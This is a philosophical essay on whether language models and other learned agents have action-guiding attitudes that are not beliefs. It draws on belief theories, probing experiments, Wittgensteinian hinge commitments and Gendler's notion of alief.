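# Do learned agents have action-guiding attitudes that are not beliefs?

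## What makes a state a belief, and what else could guide action

Philosophers usually explain an action by pairing a belief with a desire. In an example from *Belief* (Mandelbaum and Ballarini, 2025), Sydney walks to the fridge because she wants a beer and thinks there is beer in it. Philosophers have also described states that steer behaviour without being beliefs, such as habits, pretences, intentions and the working assumptions people adopt for a particular job. Whether artificial systems that learned from text or from reward have any such states is a newer question, and the answer depends a good deal on what one counts as a belief.

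Suppose a chatbot's instructions tell it to assume that cakes bake at 450°F (the usual figure is 350°F), and when a user asks for a recipe, it writes one with the oven at 450°F. Does it believe the figure? *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) used this claim among others, and found that language models with a false claim in the prompt will act on it in many tasks but often abandon it when challenged. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) found that when a small model went along with a false fact from its prompt, its answer almost always mentioned where the fact came from. A cook who had always baked at 450°F would not attribute the temperature to her instructions. Yet something in the chatbot led it to write 450°F, and if that was not a belief, we still need an account of what it was.

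An attitude is a state that an agent bears toward some content, such as believing, wanting or supposing that it will rain. The content is a proposition, which is something true or false that a declarative sentence can express. "Snow is white" and the German "Schnee ist weiss" express the same proposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the general form as "S A that P", where S is the individual, A is the attitude and P is the sentence. Different people can bear different attitudes to the same P. The chatbot's figure could likewise be the content of a belief, a supposition or a pretence. An attitude is non-doxastic if it is neither a belief nor a degree of belief. Being 60% sure that the oven should be at 450°F is a degree of belief, so it is doxastic.

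Belief and desire differ in direction of fit, an idea that goes back to Elizabeth Anscombe. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* retells her example. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he puts in his basket. If the detective's list doesn't match the basket, the detective corrects the list, but if the shopper's list doesn't match, the shopper has bought the wrong things. Beliefs are like the detective's list because they are supposed to match the world. Desires and intentions are like the shopper's because the agent tries to make the world match them. The distinction is less useful for supposing. A supposition that cakes bake at 450°F describes the world, as the detective's list does, but someone who supposes it for an exercise has made no mistake if it is false.

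### The marks of belief

Unlike supposing, believing has truth as its standard of correctness, and many philosophers treat this as central to belief. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who is not the head chef at a French restaurant. If she believes that she is, her belief is defective simply because it is false, even if it makes her more confident in the kitchen. If she imagines that she is, nothing has gone wrong. Both states represent her as head chef, so finding that a system represents a proposition is not enough to show that the system believes it, and this applies to the chatbot's oven too.

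Beliefs also respond to evidence. Seeing rain typically produces the belief that it is raining, and seeing the sky clear typically removes it. How strictly this holds is disputed, because delusions and some religious and political convictions seem to resist evidence but otherwise behave like beliefs. Mandelbaum and Ballarini describe three options: beliefs need not respond to evidence, the resistant states are a different kind of attitude, or these states would respond if something else, such as the protection of a person's self-image, did not mask the response. The choice also matters for machines, because a state's resistance to evidence suggests that it is an attitude other than belief only if one has already rejected the other two options.

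A belief combines with other beliefs in inference. In *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, Stich used this inferential integration, together with access to consciousness, to separate beliefs from the lower-level states that help cause them. Access to consciousness is hard to test in a machine, so a test for machine belief has to rely mostly on inference. For example, someone who really believed that cakes bake at 450°F would draw conclusions about burn precautions in commercial bakeries and how fast ovens wear out. Slocum and colleagues asked their models about such conclusions.

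Finally, a belief holds across contexts. Sydney's belief about the beer is available to her at a party and at a funeral, whereas a supposition usually lapses when the exercise is over. This mark is the hardest one to apply to language models. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that model beliefs depend far more on context than those of humans or animals, since a change of prompt can change them. When a prompt changes what a model asserts, it may have altered a belief, started a role-play or given the model a reason to mislead, and the three are hard to tell apart. Human belief may also be less unified than the ideal. On the fragmented models of belief that Mandelbaum and Ballarini describe, people store beliefs in separate compartments, and updating a belief in one need not change a logically related belief in another. Some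 context-dependence is therefore compatible with belief, though nobody has said exactly how much.

### A weak and a strong reading

On a weak reading of the question, any desire counts, because a desire guides action but has the opposite direction of fit from a belief. Anyone who grants that learned agents have desires, as Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) do in *AI Wellbeing* for some existing systems, must then answer yes. That answer helps little with the oven case, because the puzzle there concerns a state that describes how things are.

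On the strong reading, the state must also play a role that philosophers usually assign to belief, such as supplying premises for inference or representing which means will achieve the agent's ends. It must resist revision too, and it must do both without presenting its content as true. *Religion as Make-Believe*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of Neil Van Leeuwen's book of the same title, offers a possible human case. The reviewer finds it plausible that some people hold religious attitudes that counterevidence doesn't change because these people don't regard the doctrines as factual. The comparison is with a child who knows that her pretend telephone is really a banana.

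These requirements are in tension. The more reliably a state supplies premises and the longer it survives argument, the more it looks like an ordinary belief, perhaps an unreasonable one. An investigator therefore needs separate evidence that the agent does not take the content to be true. The chatbot's oven figure meets only some of the requirements. It supplies a premise, and the chatbot's habit of citing the prompt suggests that it does not offer the figure as its own knowledge, but it tends to abandon the figure when someone argues. Other work, such as *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (2026), has looked for commitments that hold firm. The models in that paper at first defended their claims, then gave them up under pressure.

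### Three kinds of learned agent

A learned agent is a system that learned through training how to choose actions. A language model is the simplest case. In the strict sense, it is a function that takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a probability for each possible next token (Shanahan 2024, *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*). It does nothing until someone builds it into a larger system such as a chatbot, though people often use the same name for both.

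Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* describes the two phases in which developers usually train these models. In pre-training, they give the model the start of a text and adjust its parameters so that it assigns a higher probability to what came next. For instance, the model learns to favour "way" after "every unhappy family is unhappy in its own". In fine-tuning, people or other AI systems rate the model's responses, and developers push it toward the kind that earns high ratings.

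For Hofweber and colleagues, the difference between pre-training and fine-tuning determines whether a model can have beliefs. The internal states of a purely pre-trained model have the function of capturing the training text. Suppose the model builds an internal picture of the world because that helps with prediction. If a simpler but false picture predicted the text better, it would fulfill that function and would not be defective. Truth is not the picture's standard of correctness, so the picture is not a belief. Fine-tuning can change this when raters reward truthfulness, because representing the truth then becomes part of the internal states' function. Perception through a camera might do the same, as might training on text selected for its truth. Hofweber and colleagues concede that human raters reward what they believe to be true, which may not be close enough to truth itself.

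A common reply to such doubts is that the doubters confuse what a system was trained to do with how it does it. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that humans, who are partly the product of a process that maximises inclusive genetic fitness, still track the truth in many domains. This counts against the claim that a next-word predictor could not track truth. It mostly doesn't affect the argument of Hofweber and colleagues, who grant that the predictor may represent the world correctly and ask what would count as its going wrong. If Hofweber and colleagues are right, a pre-trained model already contains representations that shape its output and are not beliefs, though this doesn't settle whether those representations are attitudes.

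A language agent is a language model that runs in a loop with memory, goals and tools, so that it can act over many steps. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini take their main example from Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each inhabitant starts with a written backstory. A program records what the inhabitant observes as sentences in a "memory stream". It has the language model score those memories for importance, draw general conclusions from them, and then plan the inhabitant's day. One inhabitant, whose backstory included the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party, invited the neighbours and asked what activities they would like.

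A reinforcement learner is a system that developers train by rewarding the outcomes of its own actions. It may have no language at all, like a program that learns to play a video game from the score. Some language models are also reinforcement learners, since fine-tuning on human ratings is often a form of reinforcement learning. But the two categories provide different evidence about belief. The best sign that someone does not believe what they say is that they act against it, and Smith and colleagues observe that a purely conversational model has hardly any actions apart from its utterances. If it contradicts itself, nothing else it does shows which statement to take as its belief. An agent that sets a real or simulated oven gives an observer more evidence.

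### What having an attitude consists in

Even if people knew everything the chatbot does and everything that happens inside it, they would disagree about whether it believes or supposes anything, because they disagree about what it is to have an attitude. Philosophers developed the four main theories of attitudes mostly for belief, but each extends to the other attitudes.

According to representationalism, to believe that P is to have an internal representation with the content P that plays the right part in one's thinking. Eric Schwitzgebel, who rejects the view, judged in *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective* (2022) that it was probably the dominant one. Jerry Fodor's version takes the representations to be sentences in an inner language of thought, and philosophers speak loosely of a "belief box" that holds the believed ones. The theory easily allows for attitudes that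 are not beliefs, since the same sentence could be in a box for suppositions or desires instead. It also seems to fit language agents well. Their memories are English sentences that help to cause what they do, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that their language of thought is English. But the sentence about the oven in the chatbot's instructions is also English and also causes behaviour, and whether it is a belief depends on the role it plays, not on its mere presence there. Representationalism also has trouble with patterns of behaviour that are not explicitly represented. A chess program may almost always bring its queen out early although its code contains no instruction to do so. Anyone who counts that pattern as a belief is starting to give up the requirement of a representation.

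Dispositionalists hold that to believe that P is to be disposed to act and react as though P were the case, whatever one's internal makeup. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Rudolfo, an alien who becomes a tax lawyer and football fan. It seems natural to say that Rudolfo believes a field goal is worth three points, even if we know nothing about what is in his head. Robert Stalnaker defined belief and desire together, because no single belief fixes behaviour. Someone who thinks it will rain takes an umbrella only if she minds getting wet. On Stalnaker's account, someone desires that P if she is inclined to act in ways that would make P true if her beliefs were correct. She believes that P if she is inclined to act in ways that would get her what she wants if P and her other beliefs were true. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini note that, on such a definition, even a simple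 reinforcement learner could have beliefs, provided that it responded to changes in its surroundings in ways that promoted its goals. Schwitzgebel adds dispositions to have conscious experiences, so a machine without consciousness could be at most a borderline believer. A dispositionalist would look at how the chatbot behaves with the oven figure across many settings, and might well find an in-between case of belief.

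Interpretationists also start from behaviour, but they ask how an observer could interpret it. Daniel Dennett calls this taking the intentional stance, which means treating a system as a rational agent with certain beliefs and desires and seeing whether that predicts what it will do. If a woman boards up her windows and stocks up on provisions, the belief that a hurricane may be coming explains both actions. Smith and colleagues adopt this view for language models and explain why it is hard to apply. One can often work out a belief, desire or action from the other two, and with animals one can usually guess the desire, since much of what they do is feeding or fleeing. With a language model, both the beliefs and the desires are uncertain. In a similar spirit, *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tests statistically whether one hidden number, inferred from a model's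 outputs and read as its degree of belief, predicts its answers to new prompts. Dennett and Donald Davidson both accept that two interpretations may do equally well and that there may then be no fact about which is correct. If "believes 450°F" and "is supposing 450°F" predicted the chatbot's behaviour equally well in every setting, an interpretationist could say there is nothing more to discover about which state it is in.

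Functionalism defines an attitude by its typical causes and effects. A hard drive can be plastic or steel, magnetic or optical, as long as it plays the right role in a computer, and functionalists say something similar about belief. Looking at a red shirt in good light typically causes the belief that it is red. Believing that an action will lead to some outcome, together with wanting that outcome, typically causes an intention to act. Functionalism is compatible with the other three theories, and one can regard dispositionalism as the version that counts only effects. Whether language agents have beliefs on this view depends largely on where the list of causes and effects comes from. If it comes from common sense, as David Lewis proposed, they may well qualify, since their designers built them to work that way. If it comes from the empirical science of human thinking, they may not. In the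 oven example, functionalism is useful because it considers causes. A belief and a supposition can produce the same recipe, but instructions can install or cancel a supposition, while a belief ordinarily forms and disappears in response to evidence. Varying the evidence and the instructions might therefore distinguish the two, though counting recipes will not.

### Measuring attitudes from answers and from the inside

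One way to measure belief in a model is to ask it. Hofweber and colleagues propose a degree of belief, or credence, that comes straight from the model's own probabilities. Put the question "Is it the case that p?" and add up the probabilities of all the ways of assenting, such as "yes" and "indeed", to get as(p). Do the same for the ways of dissenting to get ds(p). The credence is then

cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p)).

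If a model gives a probability of 0.6 to assent, 0.2 to dissent and the rest to evasions, the formula puts its credence in p at 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. The paper restricts this measure to belief that a model reveals in its answers, and says that it would fail for a model that lies. It would presumably also mislead about a model that is playing along. A chatbot just told to assume 450°F may say yes with high probability when asked whether that is the temperature, and the formula would count this as a strong belief.

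Researchers can also examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a text. They can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to read information from the activations. In steering, they alter the activations and check whether the output changes accordingly.

Goldstein and Levinstein illustrate both kinds of experiment with Othello-GPT, a model that Li and colleagues trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Probes could classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or blank from the model's activations, with an error rate of 1.7%. That left open whether the model used this information, since a powerful enough probe might have computed the board from a record of the moves. So the experimenters edited the activations to represent a different board, and the model's predicted moves changed to match. This is good evidence of a representation that guides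 behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein do not think such a representation is enough for belief, which on nearly every theory also involves dispositions to act, and they find the evidence for those dispositions in language models suggestive but inconclusive.

Probes for truth have had a harder time. One early set scored above 80% at sorting true statements from false ones about common facts, and fell to between 40% and 60% once Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". The probes had picked up something that went along with truth in the original data. Being widely believed, or easy to check online, would do that. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore set four standards for a belief-like representation, each of which a system can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

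- accuracy: it is mostly right on questions where the model should know the answer;
- coherence: it gives consistent verdicts on rephrasings, negations and combinations of sentences;
- uniformity: it works the same way for cities as for numbers;
- use: the model draws on it in deciding what to output.

They are looking for an internal tag that marks a sentence as true or false. In the oven example, a model that wrote 450°F into a recipe while tagging the claim as false would be acting on something it did not believe.

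Besides serving as a test, steering can set a model's prediction directly. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) compares ways of bringing nine open-weight models to the same prediction, a 0.55 chance of heads. The methods include letting the model observe outcomes, telling it the rate and steering its activations. Models that gave the same prediction could still respond differently to new evidence, and the largest models came no closer than the smallest to weighing the evidence as an ideal observer would. Likewise, two chatbots that both say 450°F may give different answers after being shown a cookbook.

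## Hinge commitments: certainties said not to be beliefs

A cook who doubts that cakes bake at 450°F can look in a cookbook. While she reads, she takes it for granted that the printed words mean what they usually mean, and that she has hands to turn the pages. She has not checked either, and to check them she would have to take other things for granted. The Austrian philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein thought that all doubt and inquiry depend on certainties like these. Philosophers now call them hinge commitments, and some argue that they are not beliefs.

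Wittgenstein wrote about hinge commitments in notebooks between late 1949 and 27 April 1951, two days before he died. His editors published a selection in 1969, and P. M. S. Hacker has since produced a new edition and translation, Wittgenstein's *On Certainty* (2025). The notes respond to G. E. Moore, who claimed to know, without being able to prove it, that he had two hands and that the earth had existed long before his birth. Moyal-Sharrock and Pritchard explain in *Wittgenstein on Knowledge and Certainty* that Wittgenstein agreed Moore could not sensibly doubt these things but denied that he knew them. Someone who knows something can say how she made sure of it. In normal circumstances Moore could not make sure that he had hands, because no evidence he could cite would be more certain than the fact that he had them.

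Doubt also needs grounds. Suppose someone doubts that the earth existed before she was born. Wittgenstein asked what evidence there could be against it, and whether a document would count. But a document is evidence about the past only if there was a past in which somebody wrote it. Likewise, someone who doubts that this is a hand must be sure what "hand" means before she can state her doubt. Wittgenstein wrote, "If I want the door to turn, the hinges must stay put." He added that the trouble is not a lack of time to investigate everything, and indeed each further investigation would need hinges of its own.

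He also separated these certainties from things we are merely very sure of. If water froze over a gas flame, he would be astonished, but he would assume that some unknown factor was responsible and leave the explanation to physicists. But if he had to doubt that the person in front of him was his old friend, he would no longer know what to trust.

This argument shows at most that something must stand fast whenever anyone inquires. It doesn't show that the same things must stand fast every time, or that they are true. It also leaves open what kind of state a person is in when something stands fast for her.

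### Certainty that does not answer to reasons

Pritchard (2019), in *Skepticism and Epistemic Angst, Redux*, holds that she is in a state unlike any other. He argues as follows:

1. In the sense of "belief" that matters for knowledge, nobody can go on believing something while recognising that she has no rational basis for thinking it true.
2. People stay certain of their hinge commitments even when they recognise that they have no rational basis for them.
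3. So hinge commitments are not beliefs in that sense.

Pritchard calls this sense "K-apt" belief, the kind that can be part of rationally grounded knowledge. If Sydney admitted she had no reason to think there was beer in the fridge but remained convinced that there was, he would call her state something else, such as wishful thinking. The second premise is about what people do. A student might conclude from reading Wittgenstein that she has no grounds for thinking she has hands, and might even announce that she doubts it. But when she then picks up her bag, she shows that the doubt was not real.

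A difficulty is that hinge commitments change, often for what look like good reasons. Someone who wakes up in hospital after a car crash may wonder whether she still has both hands, and look. Pritchard explains this by saying that all our particular hinge commitments express one general certainty, that we are not radically and fundamentally in error, which he calls the über hinge commitment. Which particular claims express it depends on a person's other beliefs. Today a person's certainty that she has never been to the moon is a hinge commitment. If space travel became so easy that people could go there without noticing, that certainty would become an ordinary belief, like a belief about which English towns she has visited. Evidence would have changed her beliefs about space travel, and the hinge commitment would have lapsed as a result.

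On this view, hinge commitments are not working assumptions either. A person can accept a claim for some purpose while undecided about whether it is true, but in normal circumstances nobody is undecided about whether they have hands.

Pritchard wants the conclusion because it would block an argument for scepticism, the view that we know nothing about the world around us. Someone who knows that she is wearing a red coat can deduce that she is not a bodiless brain to which a computer feeds illusions. Very plausibly, if she believes this because she deduced it from something she knows, she knows it too. Yet nobody seems able to know such a thing, so the sceptic infers that she did not know about the coat either. If her certainty that she is not such a brain is a hinge commitment, the deduction never produces the K-apt belief that this principle about deduction requires, and the sceptic's inference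 fails. Annalisa Coliva, who has her own account of hinges, thinks that merely insisting on this would sound ad hoc. Pritchard replies that he has argued for it, from the test in the first premise.

### Ways of acting

Pritchard holds that a hinge commitment still has a proposition as its content, such as that one has hands. Moyal-Sharrock (2016) denies this in *The Animal in Epistemology*, where she writes that certainty is "a way of acting, not a tacit belief".

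Moyal-Sharrock starts from the old problem that if every belief needs support from another belief, the chain of support never ends. Philosophers have usually tried to stop this regress with basic beliefs that need no support. She thinks that more propositions cannot stop it, and that it ends only in something that is neither true nor false, which she calls a hinge certainty. She says that to the person who has it, a hinge certainty is like reaching for a towel without thinking, while the philosopher classifies it as a rule that settles what makes sense. A rule may be useful or obsolete, but it is not true or false.

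In her example, she hands a cloakroom attendant a token, and he reads the number and fetches her coat. The exchange depends on both of them being certain that the thing is a token, but neither needs to be told that it is. If she announced "This is a token", he would wonder why she was telling him.

The notes do not settle whether Wittgenstein held this view. He often calls these certainties *Sätze*, and Hacker warns that the word can mean either "sentences" or "propositions", so a translator has to choose. Coliva takes hinges to be judgements and rules at once. In her half of her book with Pritchard, Moyal-Sharrock answers that one sentence can do either job, but not both at once for the same person. Suppose somebody in the next room is switching on an alarm and asks her to hold still. When she shouts "I am not moving", she gives him information, but for her the sentence only expresses a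 certainty.

Her account is less convincing for the moon than for hands and tokens. One of Wittgenstein's examples was the certainty that nobody had ever been to the moon, and that certainty ended with the landing in July 1969. She says that people then dropped a rule that had lost its point, as players might cancel a rule of a game. But they dropped it because they heard that two men had landed, which contradicts the claim that nobody had been there. A report can only contradict something that is true or false.

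If hinges are ways of acting, they guide action but are neither beliefs nor any other attitude toward a proposition. They are closer to skills, so someone who searched a model's activations for the encoded claim "I have a body" would be looking for the wrong thing.

### Are people wrong about what they believe?

Most people, if asked, would say they believe that they have hands. If hinge commitments such as this one are not beliefs, most people seem to be wrong about their own minds. In *Epistemic norms, closure, and No-Belief hinge epistemology*, Simion, Schnurr and Gordon (2019) ask why anyone should accept such an error theory, a theory on which a large class of ordinary judgements is mistaken.

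Pritchard answers that nobody is mistaken, because in everyday use believing something is just endorsing it, and people do endorse the claim that they have hands. He denies only that they K-apt believe it. This makes his thesis much weaker, since it no longer provides an example of a state that guides action and is not a belief in the ordinary sense.

Another reply accepts the error and explains it by the norms of belief. On this approach, part of what makes a state a belief is the standard it ought to meet. People can't feel which standard applies to a state, so a hinge commitment could seem to them just like a belief. The approach also accounts for beliefs that resist evidence. If a man got a belief from hypnosis or a knock on the head and kept it whatever anyone told him, it would still be a belief, because it ought to respond to reasons. A hinge commitment would not be a belief, because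 that standard doesn't apply to it.

Simion and colleagues set out this version and then offer a counterexample. George is an unhappy accountant in the London suburbs. One morning he wakes up in a five-star hotel in central London, and everyone tells him he is a film star. Fifteen years later he wakes up in his old bed, and nobody believes his story. Two years after that, he is a film star again. They argue that George ought by now to be less confident that he is not radically deceived. If they are right, even the most general hinge commitment ought to respond to evidence, and the norms of belief give no reason to class it separately. They conclude that hinge commitments are "garden-variety beliefs".

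Pritchard responds to a similar case from Xiaoxing Zhang, in which a man sees his hands disappear and his bed turn into a river. He grants that our whole picture of the world could be false, but he thinks that a person who really doubted it would no longer be weighing reasons and would be on the way to insanity. But George seems to be weighing reasons. He remembers two lives, compares them and loses confidence in both. He relies on his memory and his grasp of English to do this, so the story doesn't support the idea of doubting everything at once. It does threaten Pritchard's claim that the über hinge commitment in particular never changes.

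Simion and colleagues also ask how a hinge commitment could lapse if rational evaluation plays no part in its lapsing. Suppose the woman in the moon example wonders whether it is still reasonable to be so sure that she has never been there, and her certainty fades. It would be odd to deny that her wondering contributed. But a commitment that fades because she thought about the evidence looks like a belief that was just hard to give up.

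### Beliefs at the centre of the web

In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, the American philosopher W. V. Quine (1951) pictures everything we hold true as one fabric that touches experience only at its edges. The statement that there are brick houses on Elm Street is near an edge, because we can easily imagine an experience that would make us give it up. The laws of physics are further in, along with logic and mathematics. When an experience conflicts with the fabric, we can choose which part to change. We can keep any statement if we change enough of the others, or if we plead hallucination. Quine also holds that "no statement is immune to revision", and gives the example of a proposal to simplify quantum mechanics by giving up the law of excluded middle, the logical law that either a statement or its negation is true.

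For Quine, a central statement is just one we are unlikely to revise, since we prefer to disturb the whole system as little as possible. "I have hands" and "There are brick houses on Elm Street" are then both beliefs, and differ only in how likely we are to revise them. He thinks that something held because it is convenient is no less a belief. He compares physical objects to Homer's gods, since people introduced both to make sense of experience, but says that he believes in physical objects and not in the gods.

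Wittgenstein and Quine agree that some things stand fast and that much else depends on them, but they would expect different results when one of those things comes under enough pressure. Quine would expect people to revise it and go on reasoning with a somewhat different set of beliefs. Wittgenstein would expect their reasoning to break down, unless the thing had already stopped being a hinge. But a defender of hinges can explain any orderly revision by saying that the thing had already stopped being a hinge. Pritchard does so with the hospital patient, who on his account loses her hinge commitment that she has hands after the crash and acquires a belief with the same content when she looks. It is hard to say what observation would show that her attitude had changed in kind and not only in strength.

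### A certainty built into a network

With machines there is at least a clear difference between what training can change and what it cannot. Suppose that a neural network has to judge from two photographs whether the children in them are siblings. Siblinghood is symmetric: if Jack is Jill's sibling, then Jill is Jack's. Each photograph is a list of n numbers, x for the first and y for the second. A simple network could compute the probability that the children are siblings as

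p = σ(xᵀAy + b).

Here A is an n-by-n matrix, or table of numbers, and b is a single number, all set by training. The term xᵀAy multiplies each number in x by each number in y, weights every product by the matching entry of A and adds up the results. The function σ turns the total into a probability between 0 and 1. The formula doesn't guarantee that the order of the photographs is irrelevant, so the network has to learn that from examples.

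A second network could use

p = σ(xᵀ(U + Uᵀ)y + b),

where U has no entries below its diagonal except zeros, and Uᵀ is its mirror image. Their sum is always a symmetric matrix, with the same number in row 1, column 2 as in row 2, column 1. Swapping the photographs therefore cannot change the answer, whatever happens in training. This network also has fewer numbers to learn, n(n + 1)/2 + 1 instead of n² + 1.

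Suppose each photograph is just two numbers, (1, 0) for Jack and (0, 1) for Jill, and b stays at 0. With Jack first, xᵀAy is the top-right entry of A, and with Jill first it is the bottom-left entry. Halfway through training, the first network's matrix might have the rows (1, 2) and (−1, 1). It would give a probability of σ(2), about 0.88, that Jack is Jill's sibling, and σ(−1), about 0.27, that Jill is Jack's. Further training could raise the −1 to 2, making the two answers equal. The second network has the resulting matrix if U has the rows (0.5, 2) and (0, 0.5).

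The two networks now give the same answer for every possible pair of photographs. Suppose we retrain both on perverse data, in which the correct answer is "siblings" when Jack comes first and "not siblings" when Jill comes first, and both orders appear equally often. The first network can learn this, but the second has only one number for both orders, so the best it can do is set that number to 0.

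| Network | Jack first | Jill first |
|---|---|---|
| First, halfway through training | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| First, after training | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Second, after training | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| First, after perverse retraining | near 1 | near 0 |
| Second, after perverse retraining | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The second network has no way to register a one-sided sibling, and that seems to be a limit on the system rather than an attitude it has. The network does treat symmetry as exempt from revision, and contrary data can only leave it undecided about Jack and Jill. One could therefore say that the first network believes that siblinghood is symmetric and the second has it as a hinge. But a kitchen scale that stops at five kilograms has no way to register a greater weight either, and that does not make it certain that nothing weighs more.

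Symmetry does not fit Moyal-Sharrock's account here, even though her hinges are not represented claims, because she thinks hinges make judging possible. The first network judged pairs of photographs before it had learned symmetry, and continued to do so after the perverse data had removed it. Built-in symmetry is also too rigid for Pritchard's account, since his particular hinge commitments lapse when circumstances become abnormal and built-in symmetry could not lapse under any circumstances.

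The first network may not have a belief about symmetry either. Two entries in its matrix are equal, but nothing in the network represents the general claim. A dispositionalist might credit both networks with the belief because they behave alike after training, while a representationalist would probably credit neither.

A program that reasons with sentences comes closer to what Moyal-Sharrock has in mind. One version stores "If x is y's sibling, then y is x's sibling" among its premises. Another instead has a rule of inference that takes it from "Jack is Jill's sibling" to "Jill is Jack's sibling". Both reach the same conclusions about Jack and Jill. A user could delete the stored sentence from the first version or add another that contradicts it. The second has no such premise to delete or contradict, although its rule affects what it concludes. Moyal-Sharrock says something similar of human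 hinges, that a rule can stand in a logical relation to beliefs without being a belief.

### Could a machine learn a hinge?

Human hinges need not be innate. Moyal-Sharrock counts the certainty of having a body as instinctive, but thinks we acquire others through conditioning, such as the certainty that this is what we call a table. She emphasizes Wittgenstein's distinction between a cause and a ground. For example, a person who cannot see her feet is sure she has five toes on each. Past experience may well have caused this certainty, but she did not infer the certainty from it.

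If having a cause and no ground were enough to make something a hinge, nearly everything a language model learned in pre-training would be one. Pre-training causes a model to favour "Paris" after "The capital of France is", and the model did not infer this from its training examples, any more than the woman reached her certainty about her toes by inference. A hinge must also be something that much else depends on. A model that lost the ordinary meanings of words could answer hardly anything, while one that lost the capital of France would only get some questions about France wrong, so its handling of word meanings is a better candidate. An experimenter could test for this dependence by removing learned regularities one at a time and measuring how much else fails, but the test would identify Quine's central beliefs just as well as Wittgenstein's hinges.

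Language agents allow a test closer to Pritchard's. In the simulated town of Smallville, a program supplies each inhabitant with memories, which need not include the claim that they are accurate. If an inhabitant wrote "I have no reason to trust my memory" and then set off for a party it remembered arranging, it would resemble the student who claims to doubt that she has hands and then picks up her bag. But the program would go on supplying the same memories whatever the inhabitant wrote, so the inhabitant's reliance on them might be another built-in limit.

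The case of the hospital patient suggests how to find out. After the crash, she is no longer certain that she has hands, so she looks. An agent would be a better candidate for a hinge commitment if it normally relied on its memories without question, but started checking them against an outside record after finding that somebody had tampered with its files. Its behavior would be better evidence than its concessions in argument, which is also a reason for caution about *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, where the models gave up their commitments in conversation. Quine could still describe such an agent as revising a central belief in light of evidence. Pritchard's description would be better than Quine's only if the agent also concluded, with its files intact, that it had no grounds for trusting its memories, and kept relying on them exactly as before.

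## Alief: automatic responses that conflict with stated belief

People sometimes act with less certainty than they claim to have. In March 2007 a glass walkway opened 4,000 feet above the floor of the Grand Canyon, and a reporter saw one visitor gripping its side with one hand and a guard's arm with the other, afraid to move toward the transparent middle. In *Alief and Belief*, Gendler (2007) holds that people who walk out over the glass fully believe it is safe, because nobody with the slightest doubt would do so. She calls the state that makes them tremble an alief.

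A typical alief has three parts that tend to occur together: a representation of some object or situation, a feeling, and the readying of a movement. On the walkway these are the look of a cliff edge, fear, and an urge to retreat. The person's own experience or that of her ancestors has linked the three parts, so something in her surroundings or thoughts sets them off, whether or not she notices. The urge makes retreating more likely, but many visitors still reach the middle.

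Gendler also finds aliefs in less dramatic cases. She once borrowed cash from a friend because she had left her wallet at home, then searched her bag for the wallet to put the cash in. People who set their watches five minutes fast hurry when they look at them, although they know the real time. In experiments by the psychologist Paul Rozin, people ate a square of chocolate fudge and then balked at a piece of the same fudge shaped like dog faeces. All these people would state the facts correctly if asked, and would bet on them.

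### Why Gendler rejects the familiar explanations

Self-deception doesn't explain the visitor's reaction, because the visitor readily says that the glass is safe and is not protecting some other belief. Doubt doesn't explain the dart throwing either. Rozin's participants threw less accurately at pictures of people they liked, but those who hit a picture showed no relief that the person had survived. Nor had Gendler forgotten that her wallet was at home, since she was talking about that while she searched for it.

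Imagination is harder to rule out, and Gendler relies on another of Rozin's experiments to do so. The experimenter poured sugar from a shop container into two bottles, and participants stuck on the labels themselves. One label read "sucrose, table sugar". The other read "not sodium cyanide, not poison" and had a skull and crossbones preceded by "not". Participants were still reluctant to drink Kool-Aid sweetened from the second bottle, though less so than in an earlier study with a plain cyanide label. Imagining what the second label said would mean imagining a bottle without cyanide, which should not put anyone off. Gendler concludes that the word "cyanide" set off its usual associations despite the "not". She adds that people can imagine almost anything at will but cannot alieve at will.

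The remaining possibility is that the visitor believes the glass is unsafe. On Stalnaker's account the visitor may seem to believe this, because backing away from the edge would make sense if it were true. The philosopher H. H. Price discussed a similar case, a man who avoids walking under ladders but goes straight under one without a qualm when he is about to miss a train. Price concludes that the man only half-believes the superstition. Gendler replies that the walkway is different. If her child were in danger on the far side, she would cross, as certain of her safety as if the drop were five feet. Stakes that high should reveal what she really believes, but she would still shudder.

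Gendler also uses alief to explain much more of everyday behaviour, but her evidence for this now looks weak. She cites an experiment in which people walked more slowly to the lift after unscrambling sentences that contained words about old age. Doyen and colleagues could not reproduce the effect in 2012 when they timed the walkers automatically. Her walkway and fudge examples do not depend on that result.

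### Is the content of an alief a proposition?

In *Against Alief* (2012), Eric Mandelbaum objects with a dilemma about whether an alief can have a proposition as its content, such as that this bottle contains cyanide, or only a string of associated ideas, such as cyanide, danger, avoid. If the content can be a proposition, he sees nothing that separates aliefs from beliefs. Beliefs can also be unconscious, and the belief that there is a tiger in the bed also causes fear and prepares the legs to run.

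Mandelbaum thinks an alief explains too little if it is only a string of ideas. Rozin's participants avoided one particular bottle, but thinking of cyanide, then of danger, then of avoidance would give them no more reason to avoid the bottle than the window. Mandelbaum expects a mere association to have a general effect, as in an experiment by Williams and Bargh, where people who held a warm cup of coffee became friendlier in general, not toward the cup specifically.

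Mandelbaum also argues that supposed aliefs take part in inference. Fans will pay a lot for a bandana that George Clooney has worn, but much less if it has since been washed. Few of them would say that Clooney leaves an essence in the cloth and that washing removes it, but they act as if they had reasoned from that premise. A string of associations can't be a premise, so Mandelbaum suspects that the fans have an ordinary belief, though an unconscious one that contradicts what they say.

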